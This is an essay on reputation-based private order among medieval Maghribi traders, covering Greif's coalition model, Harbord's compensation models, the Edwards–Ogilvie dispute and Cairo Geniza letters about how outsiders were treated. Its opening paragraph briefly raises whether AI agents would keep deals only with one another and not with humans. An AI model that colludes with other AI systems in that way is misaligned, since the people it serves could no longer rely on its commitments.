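# Reputation-based private order among medieval traders and its treatment of outsiders

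## The problem of trading where courts cannot enforce a deal

Economists and lawyers use the term "private order" for rules and sanctions that make people keep agreements without the state's coercive power. The best-known kind runs on reputation: traders pass on news of who cheated whom, and the cheat loses business. Economists have used it to explain how medieval merchants traded across seas and borders where courts were weak or far away. When such an order works, it protects the people inside it, but its effect on outsiders is less clear. People now raise the same issue about AI agents, which are AI systems that act over many steps, for themselves or for a user. They ask whether these agents would keep their deals with humans or only with one another.

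### A shipment of flax

A merchant in Fustat (Old Cairo) in about 1050 might send flax, the fibre spun into linen, to Palermo in Sicily. Cambridge University Library's *Q&A Wednesday* describes how one Fustat merchant, Nahray, obtained flax by paying money into a state bureau and collecting tax receipts made out to the peasants of a flax-growing village. A merchant who sailed with his goods could trade in only one place at a time, so he would rely instead on an overseas agent, a trader who handled another merchant's goods in a distant port. The agent would sell the flax and write back with the price. The economists Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, use this same route to explain how the agent in Palermo could report a lower price than he received and keep the difference.

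A surviving letter gives an idea of how much an agent could gain by misreporting a price. Khalluf b. Musa, a trader in the Maghreb (North Africa west of Egypt), wrote it to his partner Yeshu'a b. Isma'il, and the historian S. D. Goitein translated it as *The Disappointed Senior Partner Writes from the Maghreb*. Khalluf had received eight bales of flax, seven of them torn open. The intact bale sold for 38 to 42 quarter-dinars per hundred pounds. A bale often held flax of different qualities, so a range of prices would not have surprised the owner. An overseas agent who sold a whole bale, around 500 pounds, at 42 and reported 38 would pocket 20 quarter-dinars, or 5 dinars. That was roughly two months' spending for a middle-class family, which Goitein put at about 2 dinars a month and Moshe Gil, another historian of these letters, at about 3.

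### Why a court could do little

Jewish traders in Fustat could take disputes to Jewish or Muslim judges. Edwards and Ogilvie cite a debt dispute that went as far as the sultan and cases in which the authorities sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. But the facts were hard to establish, because a judge in Fustat would have had to find out what a bale fetched in Palermo months earlier and what condition it was in when it came off the ship. The legal scholar Bernstein (2019), in *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks*, points out that price swings, storms, political upheaval and pirates could all spoil a routine deal, so a bad result was not in itself a sign of cheating.

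People could disagree about goods even when they were standing next to them. In a letter of about 1055 (Princeton Geniza Project, *T-S 20.122*), Hayyim b. Ammar, the merchants' representative in Palermo, described a wet bale of indigo that sat for days on the shore at Mazara in western Sicily. It was marked on the outside with the name of the judge of Palermo, who replied that the bale was not his but asked for two bundles inside it that belonged to his brother. Hayyim had a clerk record the weight and label of each bundle. One of the owners then wrote to change who should receive what, two of the claimants denounced Hayyim to the inspectors, and the dispute went before the Muslim authorities. Most of the owners lived across the sea in Fustat and Alexandria.

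The law was also narrow. In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, the economist Greif (1989) cites a case from 1095 in which a man handling 70 dinars for a merchant reported that he had lost all but 20. The merchant was certain of fraud but could not sue. A defendant could also leave. Greif mentions two Fustat brokers, a father and son, who vanished in the early twelfth century with goods worth about 200 dinars. Much of the trade relied on the *suhba*, an exchange of services between merchants. Bernstein explains that neither side could sue the other for doing this work badly or not at all.

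Scholars disagree about how weak the courts were. Greif based his account of the Maghribi traders, the Jewish merchants behind most of these letters, on the view that the law could not govern dealings with overseas agents. Edwards and Ogilvie think he badly underrated the law. But no one in the dispute thinks a lawsuit was a cheap way to check prices in an overseas market, such as the price of flax in Palermo.

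### The commitment problem

The merchant and the overseas agent face a commitment problem. Both would gain if the agent could bind himself in advance to report honestly. But once he has the goods, he gains by lying, and the merchant expects this. Unless something changes the agent's incentives, the merchant keeps his flax at home and both lose the profit.

The problem also hurts honest traders, because they cannot easily prove that they are honest. Khalluf had held on to Yeshu'a's pepper in a falling market, but he feared that people would suspect him and sold it to Spanish merchants at 133. The price rose on the night before the ships sailed, and he sold his own pepper at 140 to 142. He then moved his own sale into the partnership's account so that Yeshu'a would share in the better price. He also showed Yeshu'a's unsold goods to other people and had friends present when he took them out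 for sale. Khalluf himself is the source for all this, so it is better evidence of how much effort he thought a good name was worth than of his honesty.

Reputation can solve the problem in two ways. Under bilateral reputation, only the person cheated stops dealing with the cheat. Under multilateral reputation, people he did not cheat also stop dealing with him, and when a whole group does so, he is ostracized. Either can make honesty self-enforcing, meaning that each party does better by complying, given what he expects the others to do.

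In what game theorists call a repeated game, people face the same choice again and again. How much the future counts depends on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that is the value today of one dinar due next year. It is lower for people who are impatient or who may die, retire or move away before then. Suppose an overseas agent earns 2 dinars a year from a merchant, starting now, and has a discount factor of 0.9. Honest service is then worth 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + … = 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 dinars to him. If he can steal 40 dinars today and lose only this merchant's business, he steals. Suppose instead that he serves five such merchants, who all drop him at once if he robs any of them. He would then give up 100 dinars to gain 40, so he stays honest. With a discount factor of 0.5, the five merchants' business is worth only 20 dinars to him, so he steals.

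The threat of lost business depends on news as much as on patience. If only one of the other four merchants hears about the theft, the thief loses business worth 40 dinars, exactly what he took, and the threat is on the edge of failing. Edwards and Ogilvie, following the economist Avinash Dixit, say the main weakness of multilateral punishment is that news of cheating has to reach everyone quickly and accurately. Bernstein quotes the historian Jessica Goldberg's finding that where the overseas agent was beyond the postal routes, more than half of the transactions merchants described involved a complaint about his behaviour or a report of loss. It was just as hard to keep the news accurate. One merchant in Bernstein's sources complained that gossip had put his debt at a hundred gold coins, then five hundred, then a thousand.

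A threat must also be credible to deter, meaning that the person making it would carry it out. Ending a relationship hurts both sides, so many threats to do so are not credible. In the early 1060s Salama b. Musa wrote from Sicily to his partner in Fustat that he was dissolving their partnership because the partner had bought poor pepper and ginger without asking him. According to the Posen Library's *Letter to Judah ben Moses ben Sughmar*, a letter written shortly afterwards records the partnership continuing. Bernstein describes a more serious provocation, in which Ibn Awkal, one of the leading merchants of Fustat, sent silver to the Taherti family in Tunisia to forward to Spain. They melted it down for their own purposes, yet the two families went on trading for another four years.

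A cheated merchant may not follow through on punishing an overseas agent, and it is even less clear why merchants who lost nothing would refuse to hire that agent if he is capable. Greif proposes a selfish reason in his model of a coalition, his term for a group whose members hire one another and shun anyone who has cheated a member.

### Who counts as an outsider

An insider is someone whose complaints the group will act on, and anyone else is an outsider. Religion or birth may decide who is an insider, but they need not. Bernstein argues that a small trader, especially one far from Fustat, would have struggled to damage the name of a great merchant who treated him badly. By this definition, such a trader was partly an outsider in his own community.

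Some outsiders never get a deal at all. Greif defines the coalition as a group whose members hire only other members, so a competent and honest trader in Palermo who does not belong gets no work from them. He loses this business without anyone breaking a promise to him, so better behaviour among the members would not help him. His exclusion may even help keep them honest, if they behave well partly because membership is closed and therefore worth keeping.

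The outside partner is in a different position because he trades with a member, who can rob him. The two brokers who vanished from Fustat were holding goods that belonged to both Jewish and Muslim traders. Nothing indicates that the brokers belonged to a coalition, but suppose they had belonged to a Jewish one. The Jewish owners might have persuaded the other members to shun them, while a Muslim owner's complaint might have counted for less. He would then have had to rely on bilateral reputation, which protects a large, regular customer fairly well and a one-time customer hardly at all. More hopefully, members might treat the cheating of a stranger as a warning about how a man will treat them. Theory alone does not settle which of these happens.

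Members of the group can also harm bystanders, who have no deal with any of them. The men who denounced Hayyim b. Ammar in Sicily accused him of evading the customs tithe. Whether or not he was guilty, the charge illustrates this kind of harm. When merchants cheat the customs house, the treasury loses and the merchants on both sides of the deal gain, so neither has a reason to complain. The treasury can't punish them by withdrawing its business, because it does no business with them. Private order enforces promises, including promises to help defraud somebody else. A merchant known for keeping quiet might even be more welcome as a partner.

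A guild could deal honestly with foreign customers while keeping foreign competitors out of town and fixing prices against the townspeople. How it treated one group is therefore not reliable evidence of how it treated the others.

### What the evidence can show

Nearly all of the historical evidence is hard to interpret because people seldom have to carry out a threat that works. If no merchant was ever shunned, perhaps nobody dared to cheat, or perhaps there was no threat. A court with few cases allows the same two readings. In *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders*, a reply to Edwards and Ogilvie, Greif (2008) counted less than one per cent of the content of the traders' documents as concerned with legal activity. This low share does not show that courts were unimportant, because traders with excellent courts also tend to use them only as a last resort.

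Models are useful for checking whether everyone would do their part in an arrangement, given certain payoffs and what each person knows. Some attractive accounts fail this test. Passing it shows that an arrangement was possible, but not that anyone followed it. More than one model can also fit the same history. Harbord (2006), in *Enforcing cooperation among medieval merchants*, built two different models of the Maghribi traders, using features of their organisation that had no role in Greif's model.

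Letters bring a historian much closer to what merchants feared and expected. Gil collected 818 letters and other documents, nearly all from the eleventh century, from the Cairo Geniza, a synagogue storeroom in Fustat for discarded writings. Bernstein cites Goldberg's count that merchants judged one another's conduct in 70 per cent of the letters. But a man writing to his partner is usually pleading his own case. Bernstein also notes that 85 per cent of the letters went to Ibn Awkal, Nahray or other Fustat traders who dealt with them directly. Those were the people an overseas agent would least have dared to cheat, so the letters probably make reputation look more effective than it was across the trade as a whole.

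Court records have nearly the opposite bias, since they are full of relationships that broke down. Khalluf and Yeshu'a went on trading for years after that bad-tempered letter, until Khalluf sued. Somebody with only the court papers would know about the lawsuit but not the years of grumbling cooperation before it. Court records show whether a foreigner could get a hearing and what the judges ordered, but they often don't show whether the loser paid, and people who had no right to sue do not appear in them.

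The ledgers and copies of letters in a firm's archive are probably the best historical source on outside partners, because a historian can use them to follow the firm's dealings with strangers over many years and see on what terms it gave them credit. They are a poor source on people refused entry, who do not appear in the ledgers, and the firms whose papers survive may have been unusually large or long-lived.

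Researchers who do field studies can ask living traders why they trust one person and avoid another, which no historian can do. But the traders who answer have an interest in describing their trade as honourable, and those it drove out may be hard to find. In an experiment, the researcher decides at random who deals with a fellow member and who deals with a stranger, so any difference in honesty must come from the partner's membership or from chance. Experimenters can also add a bystander and measure what he loses. Experiments are less realistic, however, because the sums are usually small and the game lasts about an hour, while an overseas agent in Palermo risked losing the business of everyone he knew.

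## A model of the trading coalition and its treatment of outsiders

Greif argues that merchants shun a known cheat out of self-interest, because a cheat costs more to keep honest than a man with a clean record. Even merchants he never harmed therefore avoid hiring him. *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (Greif 1993) formalizes this argument, *Cultural Beliefs and the Organization of Society* (Greif 1994) uses the approach to compare two trading societies, and *On the Origin of Distinct Institutional Trajectories* (Greif 2006) gives the proofs about outsiders. Edwards and Ogilvie deny that the Maghribi traders ever formed such a coalition. Only the traders' letters can settle that dispute, but the model shows whether a coalition could hold together and how outsiders would fare.

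### Merchants, overseas agents and wages

The model has M merchants and a larger number, A, of overseas agents. Each year a merchant employs at most one agent and an agent serves at most one merchant, so some agents are always out of work. The merchant sends his goods and offers a wage, W, which stands for everything the agent earns from the job. The agent then either deals honestly and keeps the wage, or steals and keeps a larger sum, α. At the end of the year the merchant decides whether to keep the agent on.

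A war or another outside event also ends the relationship with probability τ each year, however well the two get on. An agent who loses his post finds another with probability h_h if he has been honest and h_c if he has cheated. The more widely merchants shun cheats, the further h_c falls below h_h.

Suppose a merchant makes 70 dinars a year trading alone and 120 with an honest agent, before paying the agent. He will pay at most 50 for an honest agent. An agent who steals can take 100.

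### The lowest wage that keeps an overseas agent honest

The calculation is short if an agent earns nothing while out of work. Let V be the value today of a post to an agent who stays honest, counting all his later earnings. Let U_h be the value of being out of work with a clean record, and δ the discount factor. Then

V = W + δ(1 − τ)V + τU_h

The agent gets this year's wage. With probability 1 − τ he still has the post next year, and with probability τ he has to look for another. The value of looking is

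U_h = δ[h_h V + (1 − h_h)δU_h]

He finds a post next year with probability h_h. If he fails, Greif's timing makes him wait two years for his next chance, so δ appears squared when one solves for U_h:

U_h = δH_h V, where H_h = h_h/(1 − δ²(1 − h_h))

H_h runs from 0, for a man who will never find work, to 1, for a man who finds it at once. Putting this back into the equation for V gives

V = W/(T − δτH_h), where T = 1 − δ(1 − τ)

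A thief gets α now and then looks for work as a known cheat. His later prospects are worth δH_c V, where H_c is the same expression with h_c in place of h_h. Honesty pays if V is at least α + δH_c V, so the lowest honest wage is

W = (T − δτH_h)α/(1 − δH_c)

This wage is lower when agents are patient and when honest men find new work easily. It is higher when cheats find new work easily, when outside events often end relationships, and when there is more to steal.

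In an example with 100 merchants, 150 agents, δ = 0.9, τ = 0.5 and α = 100, outside events end half of the relationships each year. This leaves 50 merchants looking for an agent and 100 agents looking for a merchant, so an honest agent's chance of work, h_h, is 0.5. T is 0.55 and H_h is about 0.84.

| Who the overseas agent is | h_h | h_c | Lowest honest wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest member, whom all members would shun if he cheated | 0.5 | 0 | about 17 |
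| Known cheat, whom the other members already shun | 0 | 0 | 55 |
| Man whom only his employer would drop for cheating | 0.5 | 0.5 | about 71 |

An agent is worth 50 to the merchant, so he will employ only the honest member, at a gain of 33 a year. These figures depend slightly on timing. Harbord lets an agent who has failed to find work try again the next year, which would change 17 to about 14 and 71 to 77.5 but leave the order the same.

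### Why members shun a cheat who never harmed them

At a wage of 17, the honest member's career is worth 100 dinars to him, exactly as much as he could steal. Much of that value comes from future jobs with merchants he has not yet worked for. A known cheat can count only on his present job, which lasts two years on average before some outside event ends it, because nobody will hire him afterwards. He has little to lose from dismissal, so a merchant must pay him a very high wage to keep him from stealing.

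A merchant who picks the honest man over the cheat therefore saves 38 dinars a year. This gives him a reason to avoid the cheat even if he feels no loyalty to the victim and doesn't think the cheat has a worse character. In Greif's model all agents are alike, so a past theft is not evidence of a dishonest nature.

But this saving exists only because the other merchants shun the cheat too. If they hired cheats as readily as honest men, both would cost 71, and no merchant would gain by asking about an agent's past. Greif proves that either pattern can be self-enforcing if the gains from trade are large enough to cover the wage. He calls shunning by everyone (multilateral reputation) "collectivist" and punishment by the victim alone (bilateral reputation) "individualistic". In the example, bilateral reputation supports no trade, since 71 is more than an agent is worth. Greif thinks that a group's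 culture and early history decide which pattern its members come to expect. He does not think they can easily agree to abandon a bad one, because each merchant would have to believe that all the others had changed too.

In the model, merchants prefer honest agents only because outside events sometimes break up good relationships. If τ were zero, an agent who stayed honest would never need another employer, so his reputation with other merchants would be worth nothing to him. An honest agent and a cheat would then each cost 10 dinars in the example, and merchants would be indifferent between them. Greif found it unsatisfactory to rest the threat on such indifference.

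Merchants also need to know who has cheated, and news costs money. In Greif's model, each merchant can pay a yearly fee to join a network whose members share their experiences with agents. A merchant who does not pay knows only his own experiences, and nobody else hears of frauds against him. Paying is worthwhile if the fee is smaller than the extra wage he would otherwise have to offer. In the example, he would have to offer 71 dinars without membership. He would rather trade alone than offer that much, so membership is worth up to 33 dinars a year to him. Under bilateral reputation, nobody pays for news because nobody would act on it.

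### What an outsider has to pay

Now suppose that a merchant outside the coalition wants to employ one of its members in Palermo. If the member robs him, the merchant will dismiss him and tell people why, but the other members will take no notice. The thief's chance of finding work among them is still 0.5, the same as if he had been honest. The outsider would therefore have to pay 71 to keep the member honest, so he stays at home.

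The figure of 71 is based on the assumption that the agent's later jobs would pay as well as this one. A lone outsider could offer somewhat less, because an agent who lost this job would go back to members who pay 17. The lowest wage that would keep the agent honest is then about 59, which is still more than the agent is worth.

It may be uncertain whether members would shun a man who robs an outsider, so Greif uses the probability that people assign to this punishment. In his proof, an even chance of punishment would halve the thief's yearly chance of rehire, to 0.25, and lower the wage an outsider must pay to about 40. A nine-in-ten chance would lower the wage to about 21. An outsider with no better choice would then hire the member, so even unreliable protection can make some trade possible. But a merchant with his own coalition would hire an agent from it instead, because that agent's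 wage is only 17.

In Greif's model of two such coalitions, if hiring across the boundary brings no commercial advantage, merchants hire only from their own group unless it is certain that the agent's own group will punish frauds on outsiders and will not hold honest service to outsiders against him. The slightest doubt about either raises the wage above 17.

Outsiders who want to work as overseas agents face a similar obstacle. Harbord points out that an outsider who unexpectedly got work from a member would not expect another member to hire him afterwards, so he would have only his present post to lose. If he has no prospects elsewhere, the formula gives a wage of 55, the same as for a known cheat, although the outsider has done nothing wrong.

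This can prevent valuable trade. Suppose that a native of Palermo, because he knows the market well, would bring in 30 dinars a year more than a member would. Hiring him would be worth 80 dinars and cost 55, leaving the merchant 25. Hiring a member would leave the merchant 33, so he hires the member and the extra 30 dinars are lost. In Greif's terms, the most efficient partner is not the most profitable one. The native of Palermo would need an advantage of more than 38 dinars to get the job.

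Members also gain by keeping their numbers down. Harbord notes that merchants would collectively prefer to have exactly as many insider agents as merchants. In the example, an honest agent would then always find a new post at once, and the wage would fall from 17 to 10. With 1,000 agents in the coalition instead of 150, work would be so hard to find that a good reputation would be worth little, and the wage would rise to about 45. Members therefore have a reason to turn away a newcomer even if they have no doubts about his honesty.

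Outsiders have more reason to hire coalition members than coalition members have to hire outsiders. If a group has only bilateral reputation, and its trade is profitable enough to support the wage of 71 that its merchants pay at home, they can hire a coalition member for about 59, because dismissal would send him back to jobs paying 17. They may do so even though the coalition ignores their complaints. A coalition merchant, who pays 17 at home, would hire from their group only for a large commercial advantage.

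Shunning everyone who had worked for an outsider would not be enough to stop these merchants from hiring coalition members. If the others would shun an agent whether he served the outsider honestly or robbed him, he would have only his current post to lose, and the outsider could hire him for 55, still less than 71. To block such hiring, the coalition would have to treat honest service to outsiders more harshly than fraud against them. In the worst case Greif considers, it shuns only those who served outsiders honestly, and the wage outsiders must pay rises to about 97. Greif adds that coalition merchants would have a motive to obstruct such work, because outside employers push up the wages that members have to pay. The coalition's agents would have the opposite interest.

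Greif thinks this asymmetry helps explain why merchants from Latin Europe moved into the Muslim world's trade in this period. In one Genoese notary's register of 1155–64, at least 18 per cent of the funds merchants sent abroad through agents were sent to or carried by non-Genoese. That fits the model, but Genoa was also developing courts and written contracts, which could have made hiring foreigners safer regardless of what merchants expected of one another.

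In all these cases, the outsider loses by missing out on a deal. Nobody in the model gets robbed, because everyone correctly foresees what everyone else will do. An outsider who wrongly believed that the coalition would protect him, and offered only 17, would lose his goods.

### Why members ignore an outsider's complaint

The formula gives the cost of being ignored but does not explain why members would ignore a man who had been robbed. Greif gives practical reasons. If the group acted on any stranger's word, a stranger could blackmail an honest agent by threatening to denounce him. Members would also know too little about the stranger or his business to check his story, and he would have no reputation among them to lose. Harbord quotes Greif as saying that an insider who accuses an agent "puts his own reputation on the line".

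These are reasons for disbelieving outsiders, so they should apply less where the facts are easy to check. If several members had watched the agent sell the outsider's flax, they would not need to take the outsider's word for the price. Greif's reasons are also weaker against an outsider who deals with the group every year and would lose by lying to it, and strongest against a stranger on his first visit.

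### Compensation in place of permanent ostracism

Harbord accepts Greif's explanation of why merchants would not hire a known cheat, but he finds a gap in the explanation of why a victim would dismiss one. Suppose an agent robs his merchant and only the two of them know. Everyone else still thinks the agent is honest, so he has a reputation to protect, and paying him 17 dinars would keep him honest next year. The merchant would have to pay a replacement the same amount and also go to the trouble of finding him, so he keeps the thief. Agents foresee this and all of them steal, so merchants stop hiring anyone.

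The gap disappears if every merchant can see every fraud, because the thief then costs 55 to hire. Harbord doubts that merchants could see every fraud. The traders' letters contain business secrets, and some writers threaten to expose another man's conduct, which would be pointless if everyone already knew about it.

Greif reports that an agent who cheated could clear his name by paying his victim, but leaves this practice out of the model. Harbord's own solution uses it. The victim has something to gain by threatening to dismiss and denounce the agent, and Harbord also shows that the agent would pay. At the lowest wage that keeps an agent honest, his career is worth 100 dinars, of which 17 is this year's wage and 83 lies in the future. He would pay up to 83 to keep that future. Stealing brought him 100 instead of 17, so a payment of 83 cancels his gain exactly. The wage therefore stays at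 17 even if merchants cannot watch one another's agents.

But merchants can now make money from false accusations. Harbord supposes that the group finds out a false accuser with probability ρ and punishes him by letting agents cheat him freely for one year. If C is the compensation and γ is what a merchant makes with an honest agent before paying him, lying does not pay so long as

(1 − ρ)C ≤ ρδ(γ − W)

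The left side is the expected gain from the lie and the right side is the expected loss. With C = 83, γ = 120 and W = 17, the group has to catch at least 47 per cent of false accusers. Harbord thinks the Maghribi habit of doing business in front of witnesses partly explains how the group could do this, since witnesses protected the agent as much as the merchant.

Harbord applies this condition only to members, but it also makes Greif's point about outsiders precise. The group punishes a lying member by withdrawing its protection for a year. An outsider has no such protection to lose, so the right side of the condition is zero for him, and he gains from a false accusation unless the group is certain to detect it. Paying compensation to outsiders would therefore be riskier for a coalition than paying it to members. An outsider might solve this problem by leaving a deposit that he would forfeit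 if his complaint proved false.

Compensation has a further advantage when goods disappear and nobody can prove how. Agents would report false losses if merchants forgave every unproved one, but permanently shunning every agent who reported a loss would punish honest men. If one shipment in ten disappears this way, permanent ostracism raises the lowest wage that keeps agents honest in the example from 17 to about 25, because agents want more pay for the risk of undeserved disgrace. The coalition also loses ten agents a year, so after about five years it would have used up its fifty spare agents and have too few honest ones for the threat to work. Compensation lets the coalition keep these agents, though some may pay for losses they did not cause. Harbord shows that merchants then also entrust more goods to their agents, if stealing wastes enough of the value of the trade.

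A coalition that forgives its members therefore has less need for new ones. In Harbord's model, a coalition that ostracizes members permanently survives only by replacing them from a large pool of outsiders, while one that uses compensation instead can continue indefinitely with the same people.

Harbord's second model is closer to the *suhba*, in which traders served each other without pay. Each trader handles the other's goods, so a man who cheats loses his partner's services and the protection of the group as well as his own work as an agent. The lowest honest wage is then

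W = α − δ(γ − κ)/(1 − δ), or zero if this is negative

where κ is what a merchant makes alone. With the example's figures, γ − κ is 50 and the formula gives 100 − 450, so the wage is zero. The two men will serve each other honestly for nothing. Greif reaches a similar conclusion from his own model. A merchant's capital works like a bond, because if he cheats as an agent, other people can later cheat him without any penalty from the group. Coalition merchants therefore prefer to hire other merchants. A poor man with no goods to trade has no such bond to offer, which is one more way of being left out.

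### The assumptions behind the exclusion result

The threat of ostracism depends on victims reporting cheats honestly, but a victim may gain more by cheating in turn. Ali and Miller (2016), in *Ostracism and Forgiveness*, study communities in which victims face this choice. They find that permanent ostracism makes cheating in turn so tempting that no relationship can support more cooperation than its two partners could have managed alone. Ostracism can support more only if the community tempers it with forgiveness, which is a further argument for Harbord's scheme.

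Greif's own model largely avoids the problem of honest reporting, because the agent holds the goods and can steal them, while the merchant has no way to cheat the agent. Ali and Miller (2020), in *Communication and Cooperation in Markets*, find that the need for truthful reports does not limit trade when only one side can gain in the short run by cheating, but that when both sides can, honest reporting is possible only at a low volume of trade. In Harbord's second model each trader holds the other's goods, so honest reporting is a less safe assumption there than in the model with wages.

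Other assumptions affect the size of the wages. Agents must be patient, and enough honest agents must be out of work to replace a cheat. The merchants in the model also live forever, so no one reaches a last voyage on which he could cheat without risking future business.

For outsiders, the most important assumption concerns what members expect of one another. Greif takes as given the probability that members will punish a fraud on an outsider, and he says that their earlier habits do not determine it. If everyone were sure that the coalition would shun a man who robbed outsiders, hiring such a man would cost 55, and every member would have the same selfish reason to avoid him as if he had robbed a member. A coalition that protected outsiders would therefore be just as self-enforcing as one that ignored them, but it would need believable complaints and enough confidence that other members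 would act on them.

The result also depends on all agents being alike. In Greif's main model, a member who hears that an agent has robbed an outsider learns nothing about how that agent will treat him. If some agents were dishonest by nature, the same news would be a warning, and members would have a reason to listen to outsiders for their own protection. Greif considers such agents only to ask how much merchants would spend on news, and he concludes that a coalition would have even more reason to pay for it.

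## What the Cairo letters show about the Maghribi traders

The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants whose families had moved from Baghdad to North Africa and then spread across the Muslim Mediterranean. In the eleventh century they traded flax, copper, olive oil, textiles, wax and many other goods. They belonged to the local Jewish communities, but other Jews recognised them as a distinct group. Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, cites a letter of 1030 in which someone in Fustat happily told the head of the Jerusalem academy that some Maghribis had joined a synagogue there. Another report to Jerusalem, twenty-four years later, still mentioned the "Maghribi people" separately.

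Whether they also formed a coalition, in Greif's sense, is a question about their letters.

### What survived in the storeroom

The letters come from a geniza in Fustat, where Jews put old writings because the name of God might be on them. No trader's complete correspondence survives. Many letters to Ibn Awkal survive, for example, but Bernstein notes that none from his own house do. Historians therefore often have an overseas agent's excuse without the complaint that prompted it. Goitein estimated that Maghribis wrote at least 80 per cent of the business letters, so the collection is much better evidence of how they treated one another than of how anyone else fared.

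About 15 per cent of the text in the merchants' letters discusses how other traders behaved, second only to reports of transactions. Greif takes this as a sign that reputation mattered, since a merchant who relied only on his own experience of an agent would have had little use for such news. He also found that 71 per cent of the traders who appear repeatedly worked both as merchants and as overseas agents, which fits his prediction that merchants prefer agents who have goods of their own at risk. But about three-quarters of agency relations were exchanges of services under a *suhba*, in which everyone is by definition both merchant and agent.

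Only about five per cent of the letters mention a dispute, according to *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders*. That suggests either that most agents were honest or that merchants tended to complain tactfully. In one of Bernstein's examples of tact, Maymun b. Khalfa, a leading merchant in Palermo, wrote to Nahray that he knew Nahray usually looked after people's needs, and concluded that the neglect of his own affairs was "my luck and fate and you are not to blame". A count of open disputes could easily miss a complaint like this.

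### The case of Abun b. Zedaka

The letter Greif and his critics have argued over most dates from 1055. Abun b. Zedaka, a trader in Jerusalem, wrote it to Hayyim b. Ammar, the merchants' representative in Palermo and his former partner. Somebody had told Hayyim that Abun had kept money belonging to a Maghribi elder, and Hayyim had replied that he was ashamed to receive Abun's letters.

Abun, the merchant whose supposed debt grew from a hundred gold coins to a thousand as people gossiped, protested that he was innocent. He wrote that Hayyim had a duty as a friend to believe him and not to spread the slander. Nahray had stopped answering him too, and Abun guessed that Nahray was afraid of being condemned for the connection. He wanted Nahray at least to read his letters. He asked Hayyim to greet all "our friends", the Maghribi travellers, each by name, and signed himself al-Qabisi, after the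 North African town where he was born.

Greif has used this letter since 1989 as direct evidence of multilateral reputation. In his account, a rumour of embezzlement reached the other Maghribi traders, and merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with Abun although nobody had charged him in court. Greif reads the greetings and signature as the writer's attempt to defend his place in the group.

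Edwards and Ogilvie dispute nearly every part of this. Abun cursed whoever had written to Hayyim on the strength of what he had heard in the "court" of the head of the Jerusalem academy, so they conclude that someone had accused him in a court of law. They think he was accused of robbing the government. The "elder" might have been any respected gentleman, not necessarily a trader. Writers often sent greetings to all the Maghribis. They say the reproach came from Alexandria, 315 miles away, not from Sicily. In their view, any damage to Abun's name merely supplemented what formal institutions were doing.

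Greif's reply on the first point is that Abun wrote *majlis*, a word for any place where people gather, such as a courtyard, a reception hall or even a synagogue, rather than *beit-din*, the Hebrew for a court of law. Gil printed *majlis* in his transcription but mistranslated it as *beit-din*. A later editor changed this to "court", and Edwards and Ogilvie, working from the English, took it to mean a court of law. Greif's correction removes the main reason for thinking that somebody took Abun to court, but it does not rule this out, since he concedes that judges could sit in a *majlis*.

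He also has a good answer about the government. In Goitein's translation, Abun asks what would have happened if the rumours had reached the authorities. It would be odd for a man already in trouble with them to ask this. As for the elder, Abun calls two known traders "elders" in the same letter, and Gil identified the money as part of the estate of a Maghribi trader from Sicily who had died in Jerusalem.

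Greif's argument has a difficulty, however, because one of his own footnotes names the dead trader as Hayyim's father. If that is right, Hayyim was closer to the victim than a bystander, and his coldness is what bilateral reputation would predict. The evidence for multilateral punishment would then have to come from Nahray's silence, the general gossip, and another letter in which Abun wrote that nobody "in these lands" would partner with him. That is still considerable evidence, but it is weaker than if a whole community of uninvolved merchants in Sicily had stopped dealing with him.

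The breach did not last forever, either. Bernstein points out that in 1059 Abun was writing to Nahray and enclosing a letter for him to forward to Hayyim, and that Abun looked after a sick relative of Nahray's in Jerusalem. Greif quotes Goldberg's doctoral thesis, in which she concluded that Abun cleared his name but had little success in keeping or widening his circle of associates. If so, the accusation continued to harm him after he had answered it. Gossip in this trade could clearly hurt a man badly, but it is less clear whether the men it hurt were guilty.

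### The other four disputed letters

Samhun b. Da'ud, of Qayrawan in Tunisia, complained to Ibn Awkal that letters condemning him had reached everyone and were ruining his reputation. Edwards and Ogilvie read the phrase as "here to everyone", which would confine the news to Fustat and Qayrawan. Greif replies that Goitein added the word "here" to an earlier translation, and that Fustat and Qayrawan were in any case the traders' two main centres. According to Bernstein, Ibn Awkal believed that Samhun had wronged him, so he withheld money due to Samhun's creditors in Fustat and did not tell them that Samhun was willing to pay. Some of the anger at Samhun may therefore have come from creditors who had not been paid.

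The second letter is from Maymun to Nahray, in about 1050. Maymun defended a man in Palermo whom Nahray blamed for some loss, and wrote that the affair worried everyone. Edwards and Ogilvie think everyone was worried because the man was the merchants' representative and handled the goods of many absent traders. Greif answers that the original calls him only "our respectable elder". Greif's own explanation, drawn from the model, is that an agent with a bad name is more expensive to keep honest, so everyone else who employs him has a reason to want his name cleared. Bernstein suggests a different motive. Overseas merchants judged Palermo by the traders they dealt with there, and Maymun was the brother-in-law of the merchants' representative, whose standing depended on the town's good name.

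The third case is Khalluf's decision to share with Yeshu'a the better price he got for his own pepper. Greif stresses that Khalluf had no legal duty to share it and was planning to cut back his dealings with Yeshu'a, and concludes that he must have been thinking of other people's opinion. Edwards and Ogilvie think he wanted a smooth end to a bad partnership. The partnership did end in litigation, but the lawsuit came twelve years later and was about accounts. Yeshu'a was a smaller merchant than Khalluf but well connected. His *suhba* with Nahray lasted forty years, and Bernstein thinks Khalluf had good reason to fear what Yeshu'a might tell people.

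The last dispute, from around 1040, best illustrates how hard it is to separate reputation from law. Ya'qub ibn Allan of Fustat accused Yahya b. Musa al-Majjani, his overseas agent in Tunisia, of failing to send him the proceeds of a sale. When people in Tunisia saw a power of attorney that had arrived there, they became "agitated and hostile" to Yahya, and those who owed him money withheld it. Edwards and Ogilvie argue that the document concerned a separate matter, that the unpaid debts belonged to the estate of Yahya's father, and that the affair shows a legal system at work. Greif replies that it was all one quarrel, and suggests that Edwards and Ogilvie missed this because Yahya's letter calls Ya'qub by his honorific name. Yahya was also liable for his father's debts.

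Ya'qub had appealed to the court several times without result. He now threatened to make Yahya's conduct known to Jewish communities "in east and west", and above all in Jerusalem, where nearly every community had representatives. Yahya wrote that he would do whatever a court decided, but that he only wanted to be cleared. His name later appears on a list of people receiving communal charity. A legal document harmed Yahya because people read it and acted on it, though no court had yet forced him to pay. The process was also open to abuse. The head of the North African Jewish community told Yahya that Ya'qub had made accusations of this kind before, and that people remembered.

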